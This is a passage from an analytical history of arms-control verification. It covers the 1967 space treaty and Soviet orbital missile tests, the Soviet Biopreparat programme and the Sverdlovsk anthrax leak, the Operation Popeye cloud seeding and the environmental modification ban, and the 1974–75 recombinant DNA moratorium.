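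The United States also could not have inspected a satellite up close. The Defense Department noted that the crewed Gemini spacecraft had shown it could meet a satellite in orbit, but NASA warned that an armed satellite might carry booby traps. Program 922, a project for close inspection, was to use interceptors without warheads, and planners considered fitting them with detectors for nuclear material. It never flew a mission because the government cut its funding during the Vietnam War. Two other programmes could attack satellites, but only with nuclear warheads, and one of them needed 36 hours of tracking data before launch.

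Cyrus Vance, then deputy secretary of defense, told senators that a few Soviet weapons might escape notice but would not be a significant threat. The Senate approved the treaty on 25 April 1967 by 88 votes to 0. Because the reconnaissance satellites were secret, the government could offer the public little more than its assurance that American capabilities were sufficient. In 1968–69 officials debated whether to discuss the satellites openly with the Russians. According to a record in the files of the National Reconnaissance Office, they decided to use only the phrase "national means of verification".

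With this kind of secrecy, other countries have to rely on what the superpowers tell them. Secure World Foundation's *Space and Verification* argues that a major space power will accept serious limits only if it can check them independently, so an agreement can cover only what the least capable major power can verify. Smaller states that joined the space treaty in 1967 had no comparable means of checking it.

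### The arithmetic of hiding many weapons

A simple calculation shows why numbers mattered so much. The percentages are invented, since no published estimate exists. Suppose that each armed satellite has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, and that noticing one is independent of noticing another. The chance that a given weapon escapes is 0.95, and the chance that all of n weapons escape is 0.95 multiplied by itself n times. The chance that somebody notices at least one is therefore

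1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance of detecting at least one weapon is 5 per cent if there is only one and about 92 per cent if there are fifty, although on average only two or three of the fifty would be noticed. The table also gives results for a lower chance of detecting each weapon, and for a case in which the weapons are all disguised in the same way.

| Weapons in orbit | Independent, 5% each | Independent, 1% each | Shared disguise, 5% each |
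|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 10% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |

The last column shows the chances of detection when they are not independent from one weapon to the next. Suppose a state hides all its bombs inside the same model of weather satellite. There is a 90 per cent chance that the disguise is perfect and nobody notices any of them, and a 10 per cent chance that it is flawed, in which case each satellite has a 50 per cent chance of being noticed. A single weapon still has a 5 per cent chance of being noticed, but the chance of noticing at least one of fifty is only 10 per cent, because they all share the same disguise.

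The chances of detecting each bomb can also be linked in a way that helps the observer. Fifty bombs would require factories, test flights, storage sites, many launches and crews trained to control them, any of which might reveal the programme even if every satellite looked harmless. The administration relied mainly on this kind of evidence when it wrote of the "associated supporting activities" of an orbital force.

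By the earlier formula for the incentive to defect, a breach stops being worthwhile when the chance of detection, p, is greater than G/(G + L). At a 5 per cent chance of detection, the loss from being caught would have to be more than nineteen times the gain. At 92 per cent, it would have to be only more than about a twelfth of the gain. One hidden bomb was therefore hard to deter, but the administration thought it would bring almost no gain.

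That judgement assumed the bomb would be aimed at a target on the ground. By Porteous's count, the single Starfish explosion had already damaged about a third of the satellites in orbit. One weapon used against satellites could therefore be a militarily significant breach. This danger returned to public debate in 2024, when the United States accused Russia of developing such a weapon.

Noticing a suspicious satellite is also easier than proving that it is armed. A government making an accusation would have to decide how much of its intelligence to reveal, and the accused state could deny the charge.

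### Why a bomb in orbit was a poor weapon

A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, while the Earth turns beneath it. A single orbiting bomb would pass near a particular city only a few times a day, and its owner might have to wait hours for it to come into position. This delay made orbital bombs unattractive, because a missile on the ground is always within range of its target and takes about half an hour to arrive. To threaten many targets at any moment, a state would need a large number of satellites, which would be harder to hide than a few.

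Accuracy was another problem. A weapon in orbit is moving sideways at several kilometres a second, so it has to fire a rocket to slow down before it can fall, and a small error in that burn can put it far from the target. A study at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, found that bringing a warhead straight down would take an impractically large amount of propulsion, but that the problem became manageable if the descent could stretch over several thousand miles.

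In a 1962 estimate, US intelligence analysts judged that ground-based missiles would remain better than nuclear weapons in orbit until the end of the decade in accuracy, reaction time, choice of targets and vulnerability. Orbital weapons also cost more. Even two Air Force engineers who supported crewed, armed satellites admitted that these would need much more thrust, and therefore more money, than missiles or bombers.

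Some supporters thought that the ability to recall the weapons outweighed these faults. A government could leave them in orbit during a crisis and bring them back unused if the alarm was false. But once a warhead began descending toward its target, its owner could recall it no more easily than a missile. Bringing back an unused bomb would also require landing a nuclear weapon safely, and technicians could not repair it in orbit.

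There was a plausible case for orbital bombs. Thomas Schelling, a leading theorist of arms control, doubted that they would replace missiles, submarines or bombers, but he thought adding them might make a Soviet surprise attack less tempting. He accused their critics of failing to consider the weapons on their merits. ACDA replied that each new weapon would provoke a countermeasure, and each countermeasure another weapon, in what it called a "grim game". If so, the first state to deploy such bombs would not keep its advantage.

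Low demand for orbital weapons also helps explain why the United States and the Soviet Union banned them without inspectors but did not ban underground nuclear tests. Both governments valued warhead tests, but neither was eager to keep bombs in orbit permanently. The United States would not give up underground tests without more inspection than the Soviet Union would allow.

### The Soviet tests of 1967

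The Soviet Union did want a fractional orbital bombardment system, which launches a warhead from the ground onto an orbital path and slows it down before it completes a circuit. Soviet engineers had been working on designs for one since 1961. The warhead could fly about 125 miles up, well below the usual path of a long-range missile, so it would appear later on radar. It could also approach the United States from the south, while the main American warning radars faced north.

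The first fully successful test took place in January 1967, two days before the signing ceremony for the space treaty. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, announced the tests on 3 November, less than a month after the treaty took effect, and said they did not breach it. The Space Review gives the reasons: the vehicle had carried no nuclear warhead and had come down before completing an orbit, and the treaty did not prohibit developing a weapon.

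The absence of a warhead was enough to keep the vehicle from violating Article IV, which forbids placing in orbit an object that carries a nuclear weapon. McNamara's claim that the vehicle was unarmed later proved correct. Buono writes that the Soviet Union kept the warheads for these missiles in separate storage until 1972. But the Joint Chiefs had said a year before McNamara's claim that the United States could not verify the presence of a warhead in orbit, so he could not have confirmed the claim by observing the flight.

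McNamara's argument about the incomplete orbit was much weaker. State Department officials, who had not known about his announcement in advance, objected internally that the treaty was not limited to full orbits. An object moving at orbital speed is in orbit until something slows it down. Some members of Congress called the tests a violation, and allied governments raised concerns privately.

The State Department was overruled. It later held that even a test with a nuclear weapon aboard would not have been a breach, because the treaty was aimed at weapons stationed in orbit more permanently. This reading fits the word "station" but is hard to reconcile with "place in orbit". The Johnson administration had practical reasons for choosing it. It needed Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered far more important, and Spurgeon Keeny of the National Security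 Council staff warned that accusations the government could not prove would discredit the space treaty.

### Detection, low value and lenient interpretation

No state has publicly confirmed placing a nuclear weapon in orbit. It is hard to measure how much the threat of detection contributed to this. American intelligence noticed the tests of 1967, which suggests that a large secret force would have been hard to hide. But historians have found no evidence that Moscow dropped a plan to keep bombs in orbit for fear of being caught. The Johnson administration also believed that a few weapons could go undetected, so the lack of confirmed cases is good evidence that no state had a large force in orbit, but only weak evidence that no state ever orbited a weapon.

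The low military value of orbital nuclear weapons explains more of the restraint than the treaty does. In 1958, nine years before the treaty, a senior Pentagon official forbade the Air Force to include orbital bombardment in its plans, and Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric later announced American restraint before Moscow had agreed to anything. The Soviet Union ended its fractional orbital tests in 1971. A 1991 Russian military report attributed the programme's decline not to international law but to the weakness of American missile defences, which left little reason to fly around them.

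The Joint Chiefs, however, tried to keep the option of putting small nuclear weapons in orbit, and in June 1967 the *New York Times* reported a Pentagon plan for an orbital missile defence with nuclear warheads. The State Department concluded internally that such a system would violate the treaty. This is the clearest evidence that the ban constrained anyone, although it does not show that the system would otherwise have gone ahead.

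Buono rejects the view that the ban was merely easy to agree on. He points to the opposition Kennedy had to overcome and to public support for keeping space free of weapons. Both governments also feared a costly new arms race. These pressures help explain why the governments wanted a formal rule, but the pressures would have had to be much stronger if orbital bombs had been better than missiles.

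Lenient interpretation of the treaty contributed least to the clean record of 1967, because the Soviet tests were unarmed and would have been legal under a strict reading too. It mattered more afterwards, when it let the Soviet Union keep fractional orbital missiles ready on the ground without breaking the treaty. By Washington's later reading, the Soviet Union could even have flown one with a live warhead. A ban on building such missiles would have limited Soviet forces more, but to check compliance the United States would have needed to know what was inside Soviet factories and silos.

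## 1969–1992: biological weapons and environmental modification, two bans with different records

The space treaty did not cover Soviet factories and silos. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned making or keeping germ weapons, work that happens almost entirely indoors, but it gave no party the right to enter another's buildings. In 1977 the United States and the Soviet Union led other states into a ban on using the weather and other natural processes as weapons. Parties to either treaty can take complaints to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban on an enormous scale, while nobody has ever lodged a formal complaint under the environmental one.

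### Why Washington gave up a weapon that worked

According to Tucker and Mahan's *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (2009), both superpowers possessed advanced biological weapons by the late 1960s. The US Army had a laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland and an open-air testing site at Dugway in Utah. Trials over the Pacific had persuaded its scientists that a single aircraft could spread germs over a very wide area. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says the US programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort when President Nixon ended it.

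Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and added toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. The army destroyed its stocks over the next three years. Work on defences against germ attack continued, so the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) goes too far in crediting Nixon with stopping all research.

Officials called biological weapons unpredictable. A commander who released germs would wait days for people to fall ill, could not be sure where the wind would carry them, and might start an epidemic among his own troops. The United States could also answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological weapons. Meselson argued that because such weapons were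 cheap, a country that already had nuclear arms would lose by teaching others to make them. According to the Nixon Foundation, the National Security Council overwhelmingly agreed that the United States did not need biological weapons.

Nixon acted before there was a treaty. Britain had proposed one in 1968, and its 1969 draft called for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged germ attacks. The Soviet Union insisted until March 1971 on dealing with chemical weapons at the same time. The final text left complaints to the Security Council instead of the Secretary-General. According to Hunger and Zmorzynska's *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (2011), Sweden criticised the lack of verification during the talks, and France at first refused to join because of it.

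The United States would have no biological weapons with or without a treaty, so even an unchecked Soviet promise seemed better than none. Kennedy had reasoned similarly about orbital bombs. American officials also assumed that cheating would gain a country little, since biological weapons could not disarm a nuclear power. In the earlier formula, they put G, the gain from undetected cheating, close to zero. They knew G was that low for their own government but were guessing about the Soviet one.

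### Biopreparat

Soviet leaders reached the opposite conclusion at almost the same time. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told them that the new techniques for altering genes could produce weapons that no enemy had a defence against. The government then created Biopreparat, a research and production organisation that claimed to make vaccines and drugs. The National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified documents, dates Biopreparat's construction to the mid-1970s, when the biological convention was coming into force.

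The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'* says Biopreparat had 50,000 staff in 52 facilities. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that it had more than 30,000 staff and that the whole Soviet effort, including military laboratories, had about twice as many. Either figure makes Biopreparat the largest documented biological weapons programme.

Soviet scientists tried to breed plague and anthrax that would resist antibiotics, and germs that would survive longer in the air. Soviet factories were meant to produce anthrax by the tonne if war came. Alibek has described plans to load germs onto missiles aimed at American cities. Russian military archives remain largely closed, so historians cannot say how much the generals relied on such plans.

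The civilian disguise was convincing because most of the equipment was ordinary. The same steel fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a bomb, and the convention permits work on germs for protective and other peaceful purposes. Hunger and Zmorzynska explain that inspectors therefore have to find out why a laboratory has its equipment, not just count it. In their view, inspectors can prove a breach in an extreme case but can never prove compliance, and can at best conclude that nothing currently points to a breach.

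### Sverdlovsk

In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a closed industrial city in the Urals. People who lived or worked downwind began to die within days. The National Security Archive puts the death toll at 68 or more. The National Interest counts 64 deaths among 99 known cases, and Alibek says he was told of about 105.

The authorities blamed tainted meat, a plausible cover story because people do catch anthrax from infected animals and sheep in nearby villages were dying too. Work crews trimmed trees and hosed down roofs, which threw spores back into the air. The KGB took hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, hid tissue samples and their own notes.

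The first reports reached the West in the émigré press that autumn. Early in 1980 the Carter administration said publicly that a lethal biological agent might have caused the outbreak. According to the Los Angeles Times (1992), the Reagan administration then based its yearly charge that Moscow was violating the convention mainly on Sverdlovsk, but some American allies and independent experts thought the evidence was thin. Meselson himself found the meat story plausible during the 1980s. Intelligence analysts were also divided. Satellites had photographed suspicious buildings, but some analysts doubted that Moscow would spend heavily on weapons their own governments had dismissed.

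It was reasonable to doubt the accusation, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose an analyst in 1980 thinks a leak and bad meat are equally likely, then learns that the deaths occurred near a secret military laboratory. If she would expect deaths near such a laboratory in 90 per cent of leaks and 30 per cent of bad-meat outbreaks, the odds in favour of a leak rise to 3 to 1, or 75 per cent. She has good reason to suspect a leak, but there is still a one-in-four chance that the accusation is false.

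A map of the victims' locations settled the matter. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson took a team to Sverdlovsk to interview survivors and victims' families and work out where each person had been. On a single day, almost all had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory. If the analyst would expect such a strip in 80 per cent of leaks but 1 per cent of meat poisonings, the odds of a leak rise from 3 to 1 to 240 to 1. The team needed the victims' addresses, which satellites could not have supplied. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that the work took two years and depended on unique access to Russian public health records.

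### The defectors and the admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a visit to France. He described a biological weapons network far bigger than most Western analysts had imagined. London and Washington protested to Mikhail Gorbachev in private because they wanted him to stay in power and did not want to endanger the nuclear talks. History News Network's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) says that the Kremlin rebuffed the protests, and describes internal documents in which Soviet leaders debated how to continue the cover-up.

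British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts said the work was defensive, but the visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. They knew where to go and what to ask for largely because of Pasechnik. Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and supplied much of the remaining information, including production plans that Pasechnik, as the director of one institute, would not have seen.

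On 27 May 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, told the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. He had been the city's Communist Party chief when it happened. A month before the interview, he had ordered an end to all work that violated the convention. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits to one another's laboratories, but the visits gradually stopped in the mid-1990s, and Russia never let foreigners into its main military laboratories.

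Seventeen years passed between the convention's entry into force and Yeltsin's admission. People in the West suspected a breach for most of that time, but nobody imposed much of a penalty. No government took the Soviet Union to the Security Council, where it had a veto. A higher chance of detection would have done little to deter the Soviet Union, which could expect to keep what it had gained and face little punishment if caught.

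### The search for inspectors, 1991–2026

At the convention's first review conference, in 1980, its parties expressed general satisfaction with how well it was working, although Biopreparat had by then existed for about six years. At the third, in 1991, nearly everyone who spoke wanted stronger verification but thought it would be difficult. The American delegate said his government knew of no way to make the convention verifiable but was willing to look for one.

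A group of government experts, known as VEREX, met four times in 1992 and 1993 and agreed that various measures "could be useful to varying degrees". Hunger and Zmorzynska think the agreement was partly a matter of phrasing. When governments discussed the result in 1994, 20 of 25 speakers said the group had shown that verification was feasible. China and India said it had shown that the technical means were inadequate. Governments still set up another body to negotiate a binding protocol, and it held 24 sessions between January 1995 and August 2001.

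The draft from those sessions would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories, accept visits to them, and admit investigators if another party made a serious accusation. The United States rejected it in July 2001. American officials said that inspectors could learn commercial secrets and details of the country's biological defences, and that a determined cheat would escape detection anyway. The second objection has some support from 1991, when visitors inside Biopreparat's buildings could not force an admission. But those visits did increase suspicion, and a state that has to explain its fermenters every year is more likely to give an inconsistent answer or have an employee reveal what it is doing. The first objection is harder to judge from outside, because only the companies and the army know what secrets they had.

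The talks stopped at once. A few years later, some countries, above all the United States, firmly opposed giving the convention any permanent institution, according to Guthrie, Hart and Kuhlau in *Chemical and biological warfare developments and arms control*. Russia has blamed Washington for the end of the talks ever since, including in a statement carried by Embassy Life, although the Soviet Union's own violations of the convention were the best argument for inspectors.

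Russia also became the first state to use the convention's complaint clause. In October 2022 it asked the Security Council to investigate its claim that the United States was running military biological work in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted in favor, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, treats Russia's accusations as part of a campaign to undermine the international bodies that deal with biological weapons. The convention has almost no rules for how an investigation would proceed. In *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*, Russia proposed that government experts spend several years working out guidelines by consensus.

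In December 2022 the parties created a working group to consider ways to strengthen the convention, including verification. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting of States* (2025) reports that the group's December 2025 session ended without a final report. By the end of August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). That figure overstates the progress, because on the first day of the August session several delegations declined to confirm wording they had already accepted in private, and even confirmed wording lapses if the group fails to adopt the whole report.

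The disputes are partly about inspection and partly about trade. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States has questioned references to legally binding measures on verification. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists export controls among the hardest subjects, because some states want easier access to biological materials and others want to keep their right to refuse a sale. According to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, the group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

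Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the conference that created the group, warned in August that the whole process could implode without an agreement. Even an agreement would not bring inspectors soon, because the draft proposes another group in which governments would discuss what a verification system might cover.

### Cloud seeding over Indochina

The environmental ban grew out of Operation Popeye, an American attempt to increase rainfall during the Vietnam War. In March 1967 American aircraft began seeding clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads, mostly in Laos, that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. The crews released particles of silver iodide or lead iodide, on which ice crystals can form, so that a cloud may drop more rain. The operation was meant to lengthen the wet season, turn the roads to mud and wash out river crossings.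 The aircraft flew about 2,600 sorties before it ended in July 1972.

It is uncertain how well this worked, but lorries kept moving down the trail. Military officials later told senators that rainfall might have risen by as much as 30 per cent in limited areas, but they could only compare the rain that fell with a forecast of what would have fallen anyway.

The operation stayed secret for about four years, until the columnist Jack Anderson described it in March 1971. The *New York Times* gave more detail in July 1972. Between those reports the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, told a Senate committee that the United States had never seeded clouds over North Vietnam. He later admitted that this was wrong. Senator Claiborne Pell pressed for a treaty and obtained a secret briefing, which the Senate published in May 1974. Two months later the American and Soviet governments agreed to discuss a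 ban.

The United States and the Soviet Union held three rounds of talks and, in August 1975, submitted identical drafts of the environmental modification convention to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The UN General Assembly approved the amended text in December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. The convention entered into force in October 1978, when Laos became the twentieth state to ratify it.

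### What the environmental convention would catch

Popeye is a good test of the convention's threshold of widespread, long-lasting or severe effects. Any one of the three is enough, which makes the convention stricter than the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC notes that the protocol forbids environmental damage only if it is widespread, long-term and severe. The understandings that accompany the convention list changes in clouds and precipitation among the effects that can count. Popeye covered thousands of square kilometres and lasted whole seasons, so repeating it against another party might well breach the convention. But the effects themselves have to reach the threshold, however large the area the aircraft cover, and a prosecutor would need to show how much of the rain was man-made. Seeding clouds over one mountain pass for a few weeks would probably be lawful.

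Article III protects the peaceful use of the same techniques. A government may seed clouds to end a drought, break up hailstorms or fill its reservoirs, and China does so on a large scale. The parties also promise to share scientific information about the methods. Negotiators had little choice, because farmers wanted rain and a general ban would have needed inspectors at every airfield with a crop-spraying aircraft. An air force can therefore learn openly from civilian weather work, whereas Biopreparat needed a false civilian purpose because the biological convention banned the weapon itself.

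The convention's Consultative Committee of Experts has never met. At the first review conference, in September 1984, 35 states declared by consensus that they had "faithfully observed" the ban. They also noted with satisfaction that nobody had needed the provisions on complaints and verification, according to *Environmental modification ban faithfully observed, states parties declare*, a report published at the time.

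This declaration is weak evidence because the states that wrote it were judging their own conduct. The parties to the biological convention had expressed as much satisfaction in 1980. By 1984 the environmental convention had also been in force for only six years, and few armies had the means to break it.

At a second conference in 1992, the parties agreed that the ban would cover herbicides if they upset a region's ecological balance badly enough to cross the threshold. The parties have not held a third conference. When the UN Secretary-General asked in 2013 whether they wanted one, fewer than the required ten said yes.

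### The case for new members

Murphy and Obregón Gieseken (2026), legal advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue in *ENMOD* that the convention is dormant rather than dead. They note that every permanent member of the Security Council except France belongs to it, and that it applies between Russia and Ukraine. Only nine states, including China, have joined in the past 20 years. In October 2024, Nigeria and the member states of the European Union promised to consider joining.

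They give four reasons for states to do so. Technology has advanced, and some scientists now discuss cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight. Climate change may tempt armies to manipulate their surroundings. Ecosystems that are already damaged recover more slowly from new harm than healthy ones do. Satellites and civilian researchers can now document environmental harm in war far better than in 1977. Only states that join are protected, and few African or Middle Eastern states have joined.

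The argument about technology is the weakest. Murphy and Obregón Gieseken believe that armed forces can now commit unequivocal violations, but the ICRC says in an information sheet that the new means of warfare the convention was meant to prevent have not emerged. Both can be true if Murphy and Obregón Gieseken are thinking of violations that use old methods. According to the Lieber Institute's *ENMOD*, most readers long assumed that the convention covered only radical new technology capable of imitating natural disasters. Jarose disputes this and would include burning, poisoning and moving land or water, if they manipulate natural processes and do enough harm.

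On her reading, the convention's clean record looks less certain. In 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti oil wells, but Iraq had signed the convention without ratifying it. In June 2023 the destruction of the Kakhovka dam flooded several hundred square kilometres of southern Ukraine. Ukraine blames Russia, which denies responsibility. Both are parties to the convention, but lawyers disagree about whether breaching a dam manipulates a natural process. Ukraine has not asked for the expert committee, and Russia would veto any action by the Security Council.

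### Why one ban was broken and the other apparently was not

The two treaties have different records partly because they forbid different things. The Soviet Union made and stored biological weapons, but nobody has shown that it used them in war after joining the convention. It would therefore have no confirmed breach if the biological convention had banned only hostile use, as the environmental one does. Some military weather projects, in turn, might have broken the environmental convention if it had covered research and preparation. Comparing confirmed breaches makes the environmental convention, which prohibits much less, look more successful than it was.

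The two kinds of weapon also differed in expected military value. Soviet leaders hoped that genetic engineering would give them new weapons, and they funded the work for almost 20 years. Rainmaking had disappointed the one army that tried it on a large scale. It needs suitable clouds and cannot produce a storm at a chosen time. The more alarming ideas on the negotiators' list, such as man-made earthquakes and tsunamis, were beyond anyone's ability. Demand for environmental weapons was low, which would explain most of the clean record even if no treaty existed.

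The United States does not fit this explanation well. It had germ weapons that worked and decided they were not worth keeping, while the Soviet Union, with a similar nuclear arsenal, thought them worth a large expense. The value of a banned weapon is partly a matter of opinion, and one government can misjudge another's opinion. Soviet leaders were not alone in wanting such weapons, since South Africa, also a party to the ban, ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

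Concealment seems at first to point the same way. A germ factory can pass for a vaccine plant, whereas bad weather happens in public. But people who notice a flood do not necessarily notice an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that seasonal rainfall in a valley normally varies by about 20 per cent either side of its average, and that an enemy adds 15 per cent every year. In any single season the extra rain disappears among the ordinary ups and downs. The uncertainty in an average over n seasons is 20/√n per cent, and statisticians usually want an effect about twice as large as the uncertainty before they take it seriously. That requires

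n = (2 × 20 ÷ 15)² ≈ 7.1,

or eight wet seasons of measurements. Popeye lasted for six. Rain gauges alone would probably not have exposed it, and in the event journalists did. A small weather attack is therefore easy to hide, though one too small to notice is also unlikely to win a battle. Concealment helps to explain how Biopreparat survived. It does much less to explain why nobody has been caught making weather, since that would have been fairly easy to hide as well.

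Institutions made a bigger difference. The Soviet military had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s and had laboratories, test ranges, generals and careers that depended on them. Biopreparat added tens of thousands of jobs. When some Soviet officials wanted to admit to the programme in 1990, they faced people with a great deal to lose. Operation Popeye, by contrast, used a few aircraft and crews who could return to ordinary weather flights. Nixon had shut down the American germ programme and turned much of Fort Detrick over to cancer research before he signed the convention. By the time the treaty bound the United States, few people there had an interest in breaking it.

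Some Soviet officials also believed that the Americans were cheating. Alibek recalled that he had assumed the United States had a secret programme until December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them derelict or converted. Raymond Garthoff, who had been secretary of Kennedy's satellite committee, later wrote that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by using double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a hidden programme. Cheating seems more useful to a government that thinks its rival may already have the weapon, and less risky because a rival with the same secret would be in a poor position to complain.

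But it is hard to show that the belief caused the breach. Soviet scientists were promoting the new weapons for their own reasons, and officials who wanted the programme had a motive to believe that the Americans were cheating. A mutual right of inspection might have weakened this excuse years earlier, as the 1991 tour did for Alibek, though his superiors might not have cared. Nobody has found comparable evidence that either government believed the other was secretly using the weather as a weapon.

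Two cases cannot show which of these causes mattered most. Expected value, existing institutions and fear of the rival all favoured cheating on the biological weapons ban and all counted against weather weapons, so any one of them, or all three together, could explain the different outcomes. The record on weather weapons is also less complete. Historians know about Biopreparat because two insiders left and the Soviet Union collapsed, but no similar events have exposed the files of every government that might have experimented with weather modification.

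The biological ban may have had some effect despite the Soviet breach. Richard Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, credits the convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread. Jean Pascal Zanders, writing in 2025 for VERTIC, a London research group on verification, sees the rule's strength in every state's refusal to admit to an offensive programme. The Soviet Union would not admit to one either, so such silence shows that governments fear the shame of exposure, but not whether they are complying. Guthrie's claim is plausible for states that considered biological weapons and dropped the idea, but few of them have left records of it, and the best-documented renunciation, Nixon's, came before the treaty.

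Comparing the United States and the Soviet Union under the biological convention is more informative than comparing the two treaties. Both countries accepted the same text, faced no inspectors, and could have hidden germs in the same kinds of buildings. They differed in how much they valued the weapons, how many people depended on making them, and how long they could keep a secret. American reporters exposed Popeye in four years, during the war. Soviet citizens who knew about Biopreparat had no independent press or legislature to turn to, and the first insider to describe it in full had to leave the country to do so.

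## 1974–2026: how scientists have policed limits on genetic engineering and human cloning

Biopreparat's scientists worked in secret for a government that rewarded them for it. University biologists usually have to publish, because colleagues give credit only for results they can read and check. In his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Fredrickson, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), calls experimental science the antithesis of secrecy. A geneticist who breaks a rule to become famous must therefore reveal the breach eventually, though often only after the experiment has been done.

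### How a profession enforces a limit

Self-policing by scientists starts with a shared belief that an experiment is wrong or unsafe. Most who hold that belief never attempt the experiment, so nobody has to stop them.

A researcher who does not share the belief faces some obstacles before starting work. An ethics board has to approve work on human subjects, a funder can attach conditions to its money, and colleagues can decline to supply cells or enzymes. Afterwards, journals can refuse the paper, colleagues can expose its author, and a university can dismiss him. Some countries also make the work a crime, though prosecutors usually depend on scientists or reporters to notice the offence.

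These sanctions deter only a researcher who expects them. One who expects applause may go ahead even if exposure is certain.

### The pause of 1974–75

Recombinant DNA is genetic material joined from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to combine bacterial genes with genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the result into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course on Long Island, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed the bacterial part of the experiment that autumn, although no rule forbade it. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

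Refusing to share materials worked less well. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, had hybrid viruses that carried genes from the same monkey virus, and he wanted recipients to agree to safety precautions before he sent samples. In August 1971, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, told Lewis there were ways to force him to hand over the samples. Lewis sent them a month later, although NIH eventually adopted the kind of agreement he had wanted.

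By 1973 researchers could splice genes easily enough to alarm some of their colleagues. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link the DNA of animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. They advised only caution with other animal DNA, so much of the field could carry on. They admitted that they were judging potential risks with little data.

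The eleven people who signed the letter included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had led the new work and were therefore giving up their own experiments. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama publicly pledged to stop work he had already begun. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, say that everyone observed the moratorium. The two had helped to organise it, and nobody inspected any laboratories, so they could not have known this for certain. But their claim is plausible, because few laboratories had the skills, laboratories relied on one another for enzymes, and anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had trouble publishing it. The pause also lasted only seven months, which made it much easier to accept than a permanent ban.

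The moratorium still caused suspicion. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes Charles Weissmann, a Swiss molecular biologist, on a complaint he had heard from a colleague. The colleague said the Americans had obtained the first interesting results and were now using a moratorium to keep others out, while probably continuing the work themselves.

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, in February 1975. Science for the People, an activist group that included geneticists, urged them in an open letter to continue the pause until the public had a say, but they never formally discussed the letter. According to Fredrickson, lawyers' warnings on the third evening about liability made the scientists more determined to agree. On the last morning they voted to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final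 statement. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, was one of them, and Cohen objected to approving words he had not seen.

An NIH committee adopted the statement the next day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines of July 1976 assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and a level of biological containment. At the middle biological level, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Some experiments remained forbidden. NIH did not relax the rules much until the end of 1978. By 1995 most recombinant experiments were unregulated, and Berg and Singer knew of no documented harm to public health from any of them.

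Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can agree to wait and then work under restrictions, but not that they would give up a valuable technique for good. At about the time the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat, a member of its delegation told the closing session that the scientific community could be united even in a politically divided world.

### Two breaches of the NIH rules

Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA in the 1970s and passed none. But NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold grants. *Pathogen Security* explains that NIH's guidelines covered all recombinant work at any institution that took federal money for it.

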